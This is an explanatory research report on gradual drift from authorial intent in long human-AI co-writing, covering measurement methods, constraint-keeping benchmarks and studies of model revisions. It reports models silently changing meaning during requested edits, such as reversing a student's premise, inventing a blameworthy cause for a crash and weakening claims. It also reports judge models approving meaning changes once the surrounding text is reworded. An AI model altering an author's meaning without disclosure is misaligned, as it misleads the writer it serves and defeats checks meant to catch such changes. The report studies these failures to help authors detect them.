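# Authorial intent and gradual drift in long human-AI co-writing

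## What counts as drift from an author's intent

In human-AI co-writing, a person and a language model write or revise a text together, such as a student essay, a grant proposal or a novel. More than a billion people now use language models, most often for help with writing (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*). In a long collaboration, an author asks for a change, reviews it, accepts it and asks for another. After thirty requests, the text can differ from the one she set out to write, even though she objected to none of the changes. The finished text rarely shows whether she changed her mind or the revisions moved it away from what she intended.

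A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction, one word or part of a word at a time. Its context window is the text it can draw on while writing, which includes the author's instructions, the conversation so far, and any attached draft. Preference training is a later stage of development in which the model's makers adjust it toward answers that people rate above the alternatives.

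Below, a "co-writing session" means a stretch of work in which a person and a model write or revise one text together. A "turn" means one request by the author and the model's reply.

### Three ways of working

Inline completion suggests text inside the editor as a person writes. In the editor that *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes, the writer presses a button and a suggestion appears at the cursor in light gray. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion up to the next punctuation mark and turns that text black like the rest of the draft. A writer who doesn't want the suggestion keeps typing. Other tools make suggestions automatically. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that offered a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. They consider inline suggestions the most common way for AI text to enter people's writing.

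When drafting by chat, a writer sends a request and the AI replies with a new passage. Participants in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues asked for ideas, expansions of their own sentences, comments on a finished essay, the rest of an essay after a first paragraph, and a whole essay. Many products now add a "canvas", which *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes as inline editing and rewriting alongside the chat.

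The author can also give the model a document and ask for a changed version. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, call this delegated work. In their main simulations, the model takes the files in its context window and writes out new versions, so a sentence can change even if the request had nothing to do with it. They note that people who delegate may lack the time or expertise to check the result. According to *TreeWriter* (2026), writers usually prefer to control changes to selected passages closely rather than hand everything over, but selecting and prompting passage by passage becomes tedious as a document grows. Long projects therefore give authors a reason to delegate more.

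The author sees one phrase at a time with inline completion, one passage at a time in a chat, and sometimes only the end result of a delegated edit. Closer inspection helps, but approving forty phrases one by one does not require the author to consider their combined effect.

### Stated intent and its commitments

Stated intent is what the author has said the text should be, including its meaning, form, tone and limits. A commitment is a single checkable part of that intent.

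In an invented case, a novelist begins a session by telling the model five things about her book: it is in the present tense, the sentences are short, the grown daughter who narrates is unreliable, the mother is unsympathetic, and the ending stays unresolved. A program could check the first two. The other three need a reader's judgment, and two careful readers might disagree about how unsympathetic the mother is on a given page.

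That difficulty also arises outside fiction. For *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) wrote 38 briefs for scientific research proposals, each with five to eight hard constraints worded so that a reader could tell from the proposal alone whether it met them. Automatic checks still covered only 104 of the 234 constraints. A second language model graded adherence from 0 to 4, and Kruthof counted any score below 4 as drift, so a single stretched constraint was enough.

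Drift is a text's cumulative departure from its author's intent, when the author did not knowingly choose that departure. Kruthof's briefs stay fixed, so any departure from them is a failure, but a living author can change the brief. A change of plan that the author makes knowingly while writing is therefore development of intent rather than drift. Intent also includes what the author has not stated. The novelist may feel strongly that the mother must never apologize and not think to mention it. The text can then drift without breaking any of the five commitments, and an outside observer would have little chance of noticing.

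### Why the intent itself moves

The standard account of how writers revise their aims comes from *Writing as Problem Solving* (Hayes and Flower, 1980), which reported on people who thought aloud into a tape recorder while composing an essay. In its model, the writer plans, turns plans into sentences and reviews the result, and a monitor controls the switching between these activities. The writer draws on long-term memory and on a "task environment" made up of the topic, the audience and the text so far.

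Writers set goals as they plan, and those goals can change. One writer was assigned to cover abortion, pro and con, for a hostile audience. She decided early on to argue that a woman should have the right to limit the size of her family, but dropped the point halfway through because her readers would not share that view. Another planned to write about individual freedom, the impact of technology and attitudes toward scientific analysis, but after considerable work combined all three into a single "philosophical issue". Hayes and Flower conceded that their model did not yet have a mechanism for such changes, and assumed that failures in organizing and translating must somehow affect goal-setting.

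The first writer's essay leaves out an argument that was in her opening plan. This isn't drift, because she weighed the argument aloud and decided to cut it. Some novelists make decisions like this throughout a book. *TombWriter* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) contrasts "plotters", who outline a story in advance, with "pantsers", who put characters into difficulty and discover the outcome by writing it. A pantser's first brief is a poor standard for judging the last chapter.

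Drift is better measured against the commitments in force at the time. *When Instructions Change* (2026) applies this idea to conversations in general: instructions become active, get replaced or lapse, and a correct reply satisfies only the active ones. A model can also make the opposite mistake and follow an instruction that no longer applies. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) examines whether constraints that a user has withdrawn still influence a model's output. If the novelist moves the book into the past tense at chapter nine and the present tense returns, the text has drifted, even though it now matches her original brief.

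The word "knowingly" in the definition is hard to apply. Hayes and Flower observed that the text written so far becomes a more important part of the task environment as writing proceeds. In a co-writing session, some of that text comes from the model, so an author who revises her goals in response to the page is partly responding to the model's sentences. Participants in a study by Bhat and colleagues built on ideas the assistant had suggested and felt in full control throughout, a pattern the researchers call reactive writing. Approving a sentence therefore can't be sufficient, and the author must also have recognized that a commitment was at stake when she let the change through. This test is still awkward to apply if the novelist rereads the whole manuscript, finds that the ending has become resolved, and decides she likes it. The resolved ending is her intent from that day, but she did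 not knowingly make the changes that led to it.

### Three edits to a novel

The edits that follow are as invented as the novelist.

In chapter one, the daughter comes home with a broken arm. The draft reads: "I show her the cast. She asks who paid for it." The novelist finds the cut to the next scene abrupt and asks the model for a smoother transition. It adds, "She stands in my doorway until the light goes out." The line could suggest menace as easily as care, and the novelist keeps it.

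In chapter six the mother misses a graduation, and a friend who read the draft couldn't tell why. The novelist asks the model to make this clearer, and it adds the sentence "The plant has her on a double shift." The novelist is happy with this change too, because her narrator lies and may well be lying here to cover for the mother.

The book ends with a phone ringing: "It rings. I count. I stop at nine." The novelist wants a slightly weightier ending and gets "It rings. I count. At nine I pick up. She says my name." Answering the phone doesn't resolve anything by itself, since the mother in the original draft might be calling about money.

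Together, the edits settle that the mother is sympathetic and that the call is a reconciliation. She now waits at the bedroom door, works double shifts and says her daughter's name over the phone. The new ending also changes how the edit in chapter six reads. Because the last page supports a kind view of the mother, the double shift seems true, and the narrator seems more honest than she should. A check of the two commitments that are easiest to check, short sentences and the present tense, would find nothing wrong, because every added sentence meets both.

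Research on model-written fiction makes drift in this direction plausible. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 stories from an online writers' forum with 4,400 that models wrote from matching prompts. The protagonist's story was usually left open in the human-written stories and closed in the model-written ones. Repeated runs on the same prompt often differed on this point, so it is only a tendency, and the models were fairly small and are now old. As for the mother, *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that relationships between characters were markedly more positive in model-written stories than in human ones. Both comparisons used stories that models wrote from scratch, so the results may not apply to editing a novel that already has a difficult mother.

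The novelist's voice may survive these changes. Voice means the features of a text that make it sound like its author. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) measures it with 13 markers of style, including sentence length, contractions and first-person pronouns, but notes that literary theory means much more by the word. Three short sentences in a whole novel would barely affect these markers. A rewrite can also keep every commitment and still sound like somebody else. Ownership, the author's sense that the text is theirs, is separate from voice and intent, and it can survive the loss of voice, as it did for writers whom Andersson and Elmqvist interviewed. Because the novelist requested and approved each edit, she will probably feel that the book is entirely hers, but that feeling is not evidence that it followed her plan.

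### Three candidate causes

The edits might lean the same way because of the model's default style, meaning the wording, tone and structure it produces when nothing in the request calls for them. Structure belongs in the definition because it can identify a model's writing even after the wording is edited. *StoryScope* (2026) tested 278 model-written stories after clichés and purple prose had been edited out. A classifier that looked only at narrative choices, such as how openly a story states its theme, still recognized nearly all of them as a model's work.

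Some of this style arises late in a model's development. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had successive versions of one open model, OLMo 32B, continue the openings of *New Yorker* stories, then classified the emotion in each sentence of the continuations. Conflict accounted for about 20% of sentences in the human originals, 47% in continuations from the version trained only to predict text, and 7.5% after the later training stages, which include preference training. The drop occurred during those later stages, but the comparison doesn't show what caused it. Li and colleagues suggest the cause could be raters who favor conventional stories or instruction data full of businesslike prose.

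Another explanation is that the author changes by adapting to what the model offers. She keeps the doorway line, the one sentence the model contributed, because it is there and it works. When she writes chapter two on her own, she makes the mother slightly warmer to match. Detecting this requires a human baseline, which is the revision the author made, or would have made, without a model. Real baselines are scarce, but Abdulhai and colleagues found one in a set of student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, which the students had revised themselves after expert feedback.

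Or the earlier instructions may lose their influence. The novelist stated her commitments at the start, and by the last page a great deal of other text separates them from the request. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. A leading hypothesis is that the growing conversation outweighs the original instruction in the model's processing. A model can stop following instructions without forgetting them. Kruthof's models could restate their constraints almost perfectly at the point where their proposals had stopped meeting them, and Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found the same split in dialogues of up to 50 turns. If the novelist asked, her model might correctly list "unresolved ending" and then write the phone call anyway.

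Simple errors can also damage a text. Laban and colleagues ran each edit in a separate session with its instruction visible, so the model could not lose track of an earlier instruction, but the documents still lost content.

The causes can combine. According to work cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, models that lose track of a user's constraints eventually revert to their default responses, so a fading instruction would let the default style take over. To begin separating these two causes, the novelist could have the assistant generate the last page again several times, restating all five commitments in each request. If the daughter keeps picking up the phone, the default style is the more likely cause. If she lets it ring, the assistant had probably lost track of the earlier instructions. Testing for accommodation would take a harder experiment, in which the novelist writes the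 same page without the assistant.

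## How departure from intent is measured

A researcher who compared the novel's wording before and after the three edits would find almost no change, but checking the five commitments would show that at least two were at risk. What a study of drift can report therefore depends largely on the measure it uses.

### Distance and direction between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model called an encoder computes from a text. Encoders learn from the contexts in which words occur, so texts about similar things get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

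cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Many programs treat any value above a fixed cutoff as a sign that two texts mean the same thing.

Similarity scores can fail badly at detecting changes in meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a "drift guard", a program for blocking rewrites that change an instruction. One test replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug". The pair scored 0.96, well above the guard's cutoff of 0.60, so the change went through. The guard missed all 56 of the meaning-breaking changes in the audit. Part of the explanation is that reversing an instruction can take one word, while restating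 it faithfully in fresh language replaces nearly all of them. In Frias's material, shared words made up about 72% of the vocabulary of a sentence and its natural reversal, but only 6% for a sentence and its full restatement. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96, and that negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

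The two strongest encoders in Frias's audit did better, scoring the paraphrase above the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons where both shared equally many words with the original. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that further training on examples of negation and hedging significantly improves an encoder's results on negation tests. But even for the strong encoders in Frias's audit, the best cutoff moved by 0.11 or more depending on how much wording the two texts shared. An author's edits vary widely in how much of the original wording they keep, so no fixed cutoff would suit them all. The audit used only ten pairs per condition, and its sentences were short software and clinical instructions, not literary prose.

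Embeddings also give a direction of change, which is more useful for studying drift. Subtracting the old version's embedding from the new version's gives a vector whose length is the size of the edit. If 20 edits of equal size point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the text ends up about √20, or 4.5, steps from where it began. If they all point the same way, it ends up 20 steps away. The definition of drift describes small edits that tend in the same direction, and a distance computed separately for each edit can't show whether they do.

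Abdulhai and colleagues used this method on student essays and found that models' revisions moved in a common direction, while the students' own revisions moved in many different ones. Their two-dimensional plot keeps only the axes along which the texts differ most, so it doesn't show changes along other axes. It also doesn't show what the common direction means, so someone has to read the essays to find out whether they became more formal, more neutral or better.

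### Changes in word frequencies

A simpler approach is to count words. If each version of a text becomes a list of word frequencies, the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the lists P and Q are. It compares each with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Suppose a fragment uses only "mother" and "cold", equally often, and a revision replaces every "cold" with "warm". Over the vocabulary (mother, cold, warm), the frequencies go from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5), and their average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). "Mother" contributes nothing because its frequency is the same in all three lists. "Cold" contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 to the first sum, and "warm" contributes 0.5 to the second. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.5 bits. It can range from 0, when the word frequencies are identical, to 1, when the two versions have no words in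 common.

Some software reports the square root of this number, 0.71, and calls it the Jensen-Shannon distance. With natural logarithms, the number becomes 0.35 and its square root 0.59. Anyone comparing figures from two studies has to check which version each used. The students' own revisions in Abdulhai and colleagues' data mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, but that range is a useful reference only for scores computed the same way.

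Word counts can show that a model has replaced much of an author's vocabulary, which matters for voice, but they are a poor guide to changes in meaning. Replacing "cold" with "chilly" would also have scored 0.5, though the meaning barely changes. "The daughter lies to the mother" and "the mother lies to the daughter" have a divergence of zero because they contain the same words, even though the meaning is reversed.

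### Overlap with the model's output

Other researchers trace how much of the final text came from the model. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, did this for 302 people who each wrote an argumentative essay with a model's help. They used ROUGE-3, which counts sequences of three consecutive words:

ROUGE-3 = (three-word sequences in the model's output that also appear in the final text) / (all three-word sequences in the model's output)

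Models often repeat what the user has told them, so Park and colleagues first removed any part of a reply that restated the writer's messages. For the novel's last page, that leaves "At nine I pick up. She says my name." These nine words contain seven three-word sequences. If the novelist keeps only "She says my name", two of the seven remain and the score is 0.29. If she rewrites the passage as "On the ninth ring I answer, and my mother speaks," the score is zero, though the daughter still answers the phone. To detect such reworded borrowing, Park and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's material and the essay.

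High overlap between the model's suggestions and the final text means that the author used the model's words, but the text hasn't drifted if she asked for exactly those words. Low overlap doesn't rule out drift, because an author can carry out a model's suggestion entirely in her own prose. The measure also misses deletions. If the model cuts a paragraph in which a character behaves badly, there is no new text to trace.

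### Asking the author

Author ratings are the only one of these measures that can capture unstated intent. Park and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they felt like the essay's author and how much they had controlled the writing. The answers depend a lot on the question. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, people who relied heavily on the model rated their essays as less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. None of these ratings measures whether the essay makes the argument its author set out to make.

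It would be more direct to ask the author whether a page keeps a specific commitment, such as leaving the ending unresolved. This would work best during the writing, before her memory of her plan shifts to match the text. But frequent questions can change what they measure. Park and colleagues' participants had to rate their confidence in themselves and their trust in the model before each new request. About three quarters said afterwards that this hadn't affected how they used the model, while 19% said it had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices.

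### Checking commitments one by one

The remaining approach splits the stated intent into individual commitments and checks the text against each one. It matches the definition of drift most closely and makes the effect of repeated editing easy to calculate.

Suppose that each of the novelist's five commitments has a 97% chance of surviving any one edit, a rate that would look excellent in a test of single edits. Over 20 edits, each commitment's chance of surviving is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so on average about 2.7 of the five survive. The chance that all five survive is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

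The average of 2.7 is correct only if every edit carries a 3% risk to each unbroken commitment, whatever happened in earlier edits, and broken commitments stay broken. The 5% figure also requires the commitments to break independently of one another. If all five always survived or broke together, the average would still be 2.7, but the chance of keeping all five would be 54%. The novelist's commitments are clearly linked, because a kinder mother makes a reconciliation at the end more likely.

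Experiments suggest that the risk isn't constant either. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase a sentence over five rounds, each starting from the previous round's version, and compared the certainty of each version with the original's. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. For radiology reports, it accumulated, and the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. A constant, independent risk of 20% per round would have produced 67%. A model can also return to a commitment it has broken. In one example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model exceeded its word limit on the second and third turns, then complied again on the fourth after a reminder. The formula shows why small risks matter over many edits, but it doesn't reliably predict what will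 happen in a particular session.

It also treats each break as a single event. The mother could become slightly kinder in each of 20 edits, none of which a reader would call a break. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss this, so the check has to compare each version with the commitment itself.

### Benchmarks of constraint-keeping

Several recent benchmarks test whether models keep following constraints over long conversations or long stories. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, using constraints that real users had given to chatbots, such as making every response snarky or avoiding pronouns. When the user stated one constraint at the start, the models' average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints stated together, and by 63% with three introduced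 one after another. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%, 25% and 40% in the same conditions. Introducing constraints one after another is probably the condition most relevant to co-writing, because authors tend to add requirements as they go.

SEQUOR differs from co-writing in two ways. Its simulated users ask a new question at every turn, so a lapse at turn 30 doesn't affect the answer at turn 31, whereas a bad sentence in a novel stays until someone removes it. Canaverde and colleagues also excluded constraints on content and constraints on which their judge models often disagreed. The requirement to use the present tense might have passed that filter, but the requirements for an unsympathetic mother and an unresolved ending would not.

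A benchmark for fiction comes closer. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 short-story tasks and gave six models the requirements for each task both all at once and over five to nine turns, with the model revising its story at each turn. In one task, the story is about a maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. Later turns add that the story must be in the second person, that she is really an android, and that she finally opens a hidden room full of sleeping children. A judge model scored each requirement as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.852 when the requirements came together and 0.742 when they came one at a time.

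Singh and colleagues also had the judge rate each story's structure from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.23 to 2.76. Among 180 pairs of stories with equal scores for requirements, the story written in one go still scored about a quarter of a point higher for structure. Three human raters, who read 50 pairs without knowing which story was which, also preferred the structure of those written in one go. A revised story can apparently meet as many requirements as one written in one go and still hold together less well, perhaps because the model had to fit the android's secret into a plot it had built without one. A checklist would not detect this unless the author had listed coherence as a commitment. The six models were fairly small (at most about 20 billion parameters) and varied a great deal, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

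Another group of benchmarks tests whether a long story is consistent with itself. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A model searches the resulting stories for 19 kinds of contradiction, from mismatched dates to forgotten abilities, and the score is the number of errors per 10,000 words. A mother who is consistently kinder than the author wanted wouldn't count as an error, because nothing in the story contradicts her kindness.

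*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) covers interactive stories in which a model narrates, a player acts freely, and the model has to follow an author's wishes, set beforehand as plot constraints. In co-writing, the pressure on the plot comes from the author's own requests rather than from a player, so it is harder to say when the model should resist.

### Models as judges of meaning

Nearly all of these benchmarks rely on a judge model, because thousands of stories are too many for people to read. A tool that warned authors about drift would probably also use a second model to read each new version. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested how well such judges work, using a method called Semantic Audit.

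Kaliutau took English passages on 80 topics and made one change to each. Forty changes altered modality (for example, "may" to "will"), 29 altered frequency or quantity ("some streams" to "all streams"), and 11 altered precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent"). Four judge models then decided whether each altered passage preserved the meaning of the original, and a "yes" counted as an error. They did this under three conditions. In the first, the altered passage was otherwise identical to the original. In the second, the model Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The third used the same reworded passages but added an instruction to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim.

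| Judge model | Planted change only | Same change, rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 approved | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The totals vary because 36 of the 960 planned judgments produced no usable verdict. On topics with a verdict in both conditions, DeepSeek changed the most. Rewording raised its rate of false approval by 60.0 percentage points, and the checklist then lowered it by 76.0. The rate rose by 35.1 points and then fell by 54.5 for Gemma, rose and fell by 34.2 for Qwen, and rose by 23.3 and fell by 24.0 for GLM. No judge approved a planted change shown on its own and then rejected it in the reworded passage.

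In one passage, "we often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "we always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this when it was the only change. When the rest of the passage was also reworded, it approved the result, calling the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded passage and cited the change in frequency. So the judge sometimes detected the problem but approved the passage anyway, which is easier to fix than if it had missed the problem entirely.

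The direction of these effects holds however one fills in the missing verdicts. Their exact size is less certain, because only three of the eight comparisons met the study's own standards for complete data and correct answers on control passages. A review of 24 reworded passages also found a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one in 20, so the checklist may have led judges to reject some passages for reasons other than the planted change. The study included no faithful full rewrites, so it can't show how often the checklist would make a judge reject a good one. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from the original only in a heading, which gives some reason for concern.

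Asking generally whether the meaning has survived is least reliable when the model has rewritten a lot, as it often does in delegated work. A monitor should receive the author's list of commitments and check each one, with the original passage beside the new one. It should also show her any difference it finds, even one it considers minor, because she decides whether "always" is acceptable. Kaliutau's checklist suits expository prose, and a novelist would need her own. Nobody has yet shown that a judge can reliably check a commitment such as keeping a mother unsympathetic.

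Checking each commitment separately also produces more false alarms. When Canaverde and colleagues tested their chosen judge on answers written to follow or to break a constraint, it flagged 98.8% of the violations but also 11.5% of the answers that complied. If such errors were independent, a monitor checking five intact commitments would raise at least one false alarm after nearly half of all edits, often enough that many authors would soon stop reading the warnings.

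People are an imperfect standard too, because even careful readers often disagree about fine shades of meaning. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two sentences expressed more certainty, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model's correlation with the group's average view was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so a model may judge these differences about as well as one careful reader.

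Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended ConStory-Bench to stories of up to 100,000 words and found that a judge reading a whole story reports too few of its contradictions. For an early version of their writing system, the reported error rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar amount between 50,000 and 100,000, although the writing had not improved. They now have the judge report only errors that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, using everything earlier as evidence. An author who asks a model to check an entire novel in one pass should expect a similar undercount, and could check it in sections instead.

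### Separating drift from a change of plan

Every measure so far registers some change whenever anyone revises a text, so a score means little without a human baseline. Belem and colleagues found that models altered the expressed certainty of between 44% and 75% of scientific findings when rewriting them as news. The same judge found altered certainty in 24% of the news versions journalists had written of those findings. The comparison is rough because the journalists' task and conditions were different, but it suggests that altering certainty at about a third to a half of the models' rate is normal for the genre. Belem and colleagues point out that repeated rewriting has no such baseline, because nobody has measured how certainty changes when a chain of people performs the same rewriting task.

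The best baseline is the same author revising the same draft without a model, which Abdulhai and colleagues had for their student essays. Where that isn't possible, researchers can randomly assign similar writers to work with or without a model. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of having the assistant, but it doesn't show how much of that effect is drift, because talking to a model may also give writers new ideas that they knowingly adopt.

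Telling these apart requires a dated record of the author's changes of plan. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around such a record. A simulated user starts with a set of goals and then adds, deletes or replaces them one at a time, so the researchers know exactly which goals are in force at the end. In the paper, "intent drift" means only that goals the user has dropped still influence the answer, which is narrower than this report's use of drift. Models scored 0.469 on average when the goals changed along the way, and 0.734 when the conversation had equally many turns but the goals stayed the same. They scored 0.778 when given everything in a single message. Most of the drop therefore came from the changes of plan rather than the length of the conversation. The tasks were mainly programming, mathematics and data work, where the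 final answer is easy to check.

With a real author, the record needs the time of each change of intent, the passages it applies to, and a saved copy of the text after every edit. If a novelist decides at 3:00 that the ending should be a reconciliation and the model writes it as a phone call at 3:20, her intent has developed. If the phone call appears at 3:20 and she first mentions a reconciliation at 4:00, the text had drifted by 3:20 and she adopted the result later. The finished page is identical in both cases, so a checker needs the times to tell them apart. The checker also needs to know which passages a change covers. For example, if she moves the book into the past tense at chapter nine, the record should show whether the first eight chapters should change too.

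Park and colleagues' system saved each request, each reply and the state of the essay with timestamps, but it did not prompt writers to record when their plans changed. Adding that prompt would be simple, though it might lead people who discover their story as they write to settle on a plan too early. Even a complete record may not show where an idea came from. An entry at 3:00 shows that the novelist chose the reconciliation before the model wrote it, but the idea may have come from the model, which had been making the mother kinder since chapter one. To estimate how often that happens, researchers would need other writers to develop the same opening without a model.

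## What a model changes when asked for one edit

Drift accumulates over many edits, so it helps to know first what a model does in one. Abdulhai and colleagues used student essays from 2021, taken from the ArgRewrite-v2 dataset, as a human baseline. The 86 university students argued for or against self-driving cars in the form of a local newspaper op-ed, and an expert commented on everything from word choice to the evidence behind each claim. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, using five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, fix the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand it.

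All three models' revisions went in the same direction, while the students' revisions had no common direction. The students' revisions were also smaller, both in the embeddings and in wording.

| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general revision | Models, "minimal edits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word divergence | mostly 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.476 on average for claude-haiku; above 0.7 for many gpt-5-mini essays | averages of 0.570 to 0.616 |
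| Adjectives | typically under 5% | up 57% to 90% | up 40% to 87% |
| Pronouns | typically under 5% | down 40% to 60% | down 31% to 56% |

General revision also increased the use of positive emotional words by 37% to 54% and negative ones by 24% to 38%.

The "minimal edits" results in the last column come from the prompt "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which the paper prints in an appendix. That prompt asks for a complete rewrite, which explains why claude-haiku replaced more words under "minimal edits" than under general revision, and why by one encoder's measure it moved the essays further than when it was asked to expand them. The figures show what happens when someone asks for a rewrite of the same length, so they aren't evidence that models ignore a request to change as little as possible.

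The grammar instruction is a better test of restraint, and its result depends on whether the model also received the expert's comments. Without them, the three models shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on the paper's scale. With them, gemini-2.5-flash shifted the essays by 0.033 and gpt-5-mini by 0.042. The expert often asked for better claims or evidence, which conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Authors create the same conflict when they paste in an editor's letter and ask only for a proofread.

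### Which claims changed

One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When claude-haiku revised the passage for grammar, it wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The revision dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's premise, which spoils the argument because the reason for waiting is no longer clear if the benefits are greater.

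A longer example shows why the students' own revisions are useful. The first draft of an essay on self-driving cars opens with a car crash that injured friends of the student's roommate, weighs both sides, and ends with the student wary of the cars and unwilling to buy one. In the second draft, the student argued more firmly that society should not popularize the cars, because they would make travelers less mindful, eliminate jobs and be vulnerable to bad weather. The general revision by gpt-5-mini also took a firmer position, but it supports developing the technology and integrating it carefully, although the narrator still wouldn't buy a car yet. Both revisions add the clear thesis that the first draft lacked, and a teacher might accept either, but only the student could say which thesis was right.

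The model also changed the explanation of the crash. The student had mentioned only a windy and slippery road, but the causes in the revision include "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention, which amounts to accusing the injured friends.

A third student opposed self-driving cars outright, writing in both drafts that they would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". When gpt-5-mini revised the essay for grammar, it weakened this claim, making the cars only "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term", and added a call for careful testing to continue.

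These essays suggest what the common direction in the embeddings might mean. The general revisions of the wary essay and the hostile one both recommend introducing self-driving cars gradually and under controlled conditions, which neither student had proposed. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the change as a move toward supporting the technology. That fits the essay about the crash, but the general revision of the hostile essay still opposes the technology and makes a more methodical case than the student's. They based this description on a qualitative reading of examples, so it doesn't show how many of the 86 essays changed sides.

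### Limits of the essay study

All the essays are about one topic, and the students seem to have worked from a shared article. The models' training also covered sensors, liability law and cybersecurity. If each model adds the same well-known points to every essay, the essays will all move in the same direction, even if the models have no general tendency to push arguments toward the middle. Essays on 20 different topics would help separate these explanations.

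Embeddings can't separate changes in style from changes in meaning, because they respond to both. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with people's judgments of whether two texts meant the same thing, and at 0.53 to 0.54 with similarity in grammar. Some of the movement in the essay study could therefore come from the switch to fewer pronouns and more adjectives. Researchers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same tool. Van Nuenen used the encoder MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare personal stories with models' rewrites, found similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, and concluded that the meaning had mostly survived. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same encoder and treated movement between drafts as a change of meaning.

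Calling the students' revisions "small" can also mislead. The student with the crash story changed the essay's argument substantially by adding a thesis and two new arguments. But most of the original sentences stayed in place, which raises scores on measures of wording and overall similarity. The students differ from a model in that they kept most of their own prose and chose their own changes of argument.

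The examples are harder to dismiss than the averages, because a reversed premise and an invented cause for a crash are errors on any topic, regardless of how an encoder represents them. The study doesn't establish how common such errors are. It also used small models that newer ones have since replaced, and it isn't consistent about which version of claude-haiku it tested.

### Newer models and fiction

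Van Nuenen's study is the closest thing to a replication on larger and newer models. In March 2026, Van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three prompts were to improve the story, to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. When asked to improve a story, all three models shifted each of 13 style markers in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking for a "rewrite" instead of an improvement made almost no difference.

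Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. It curbed their additions more than their deletions. The increase in emotion words shrank by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%. An author who makes this request may get a less ornate rewrite that still loses much of what made the story sound like her.

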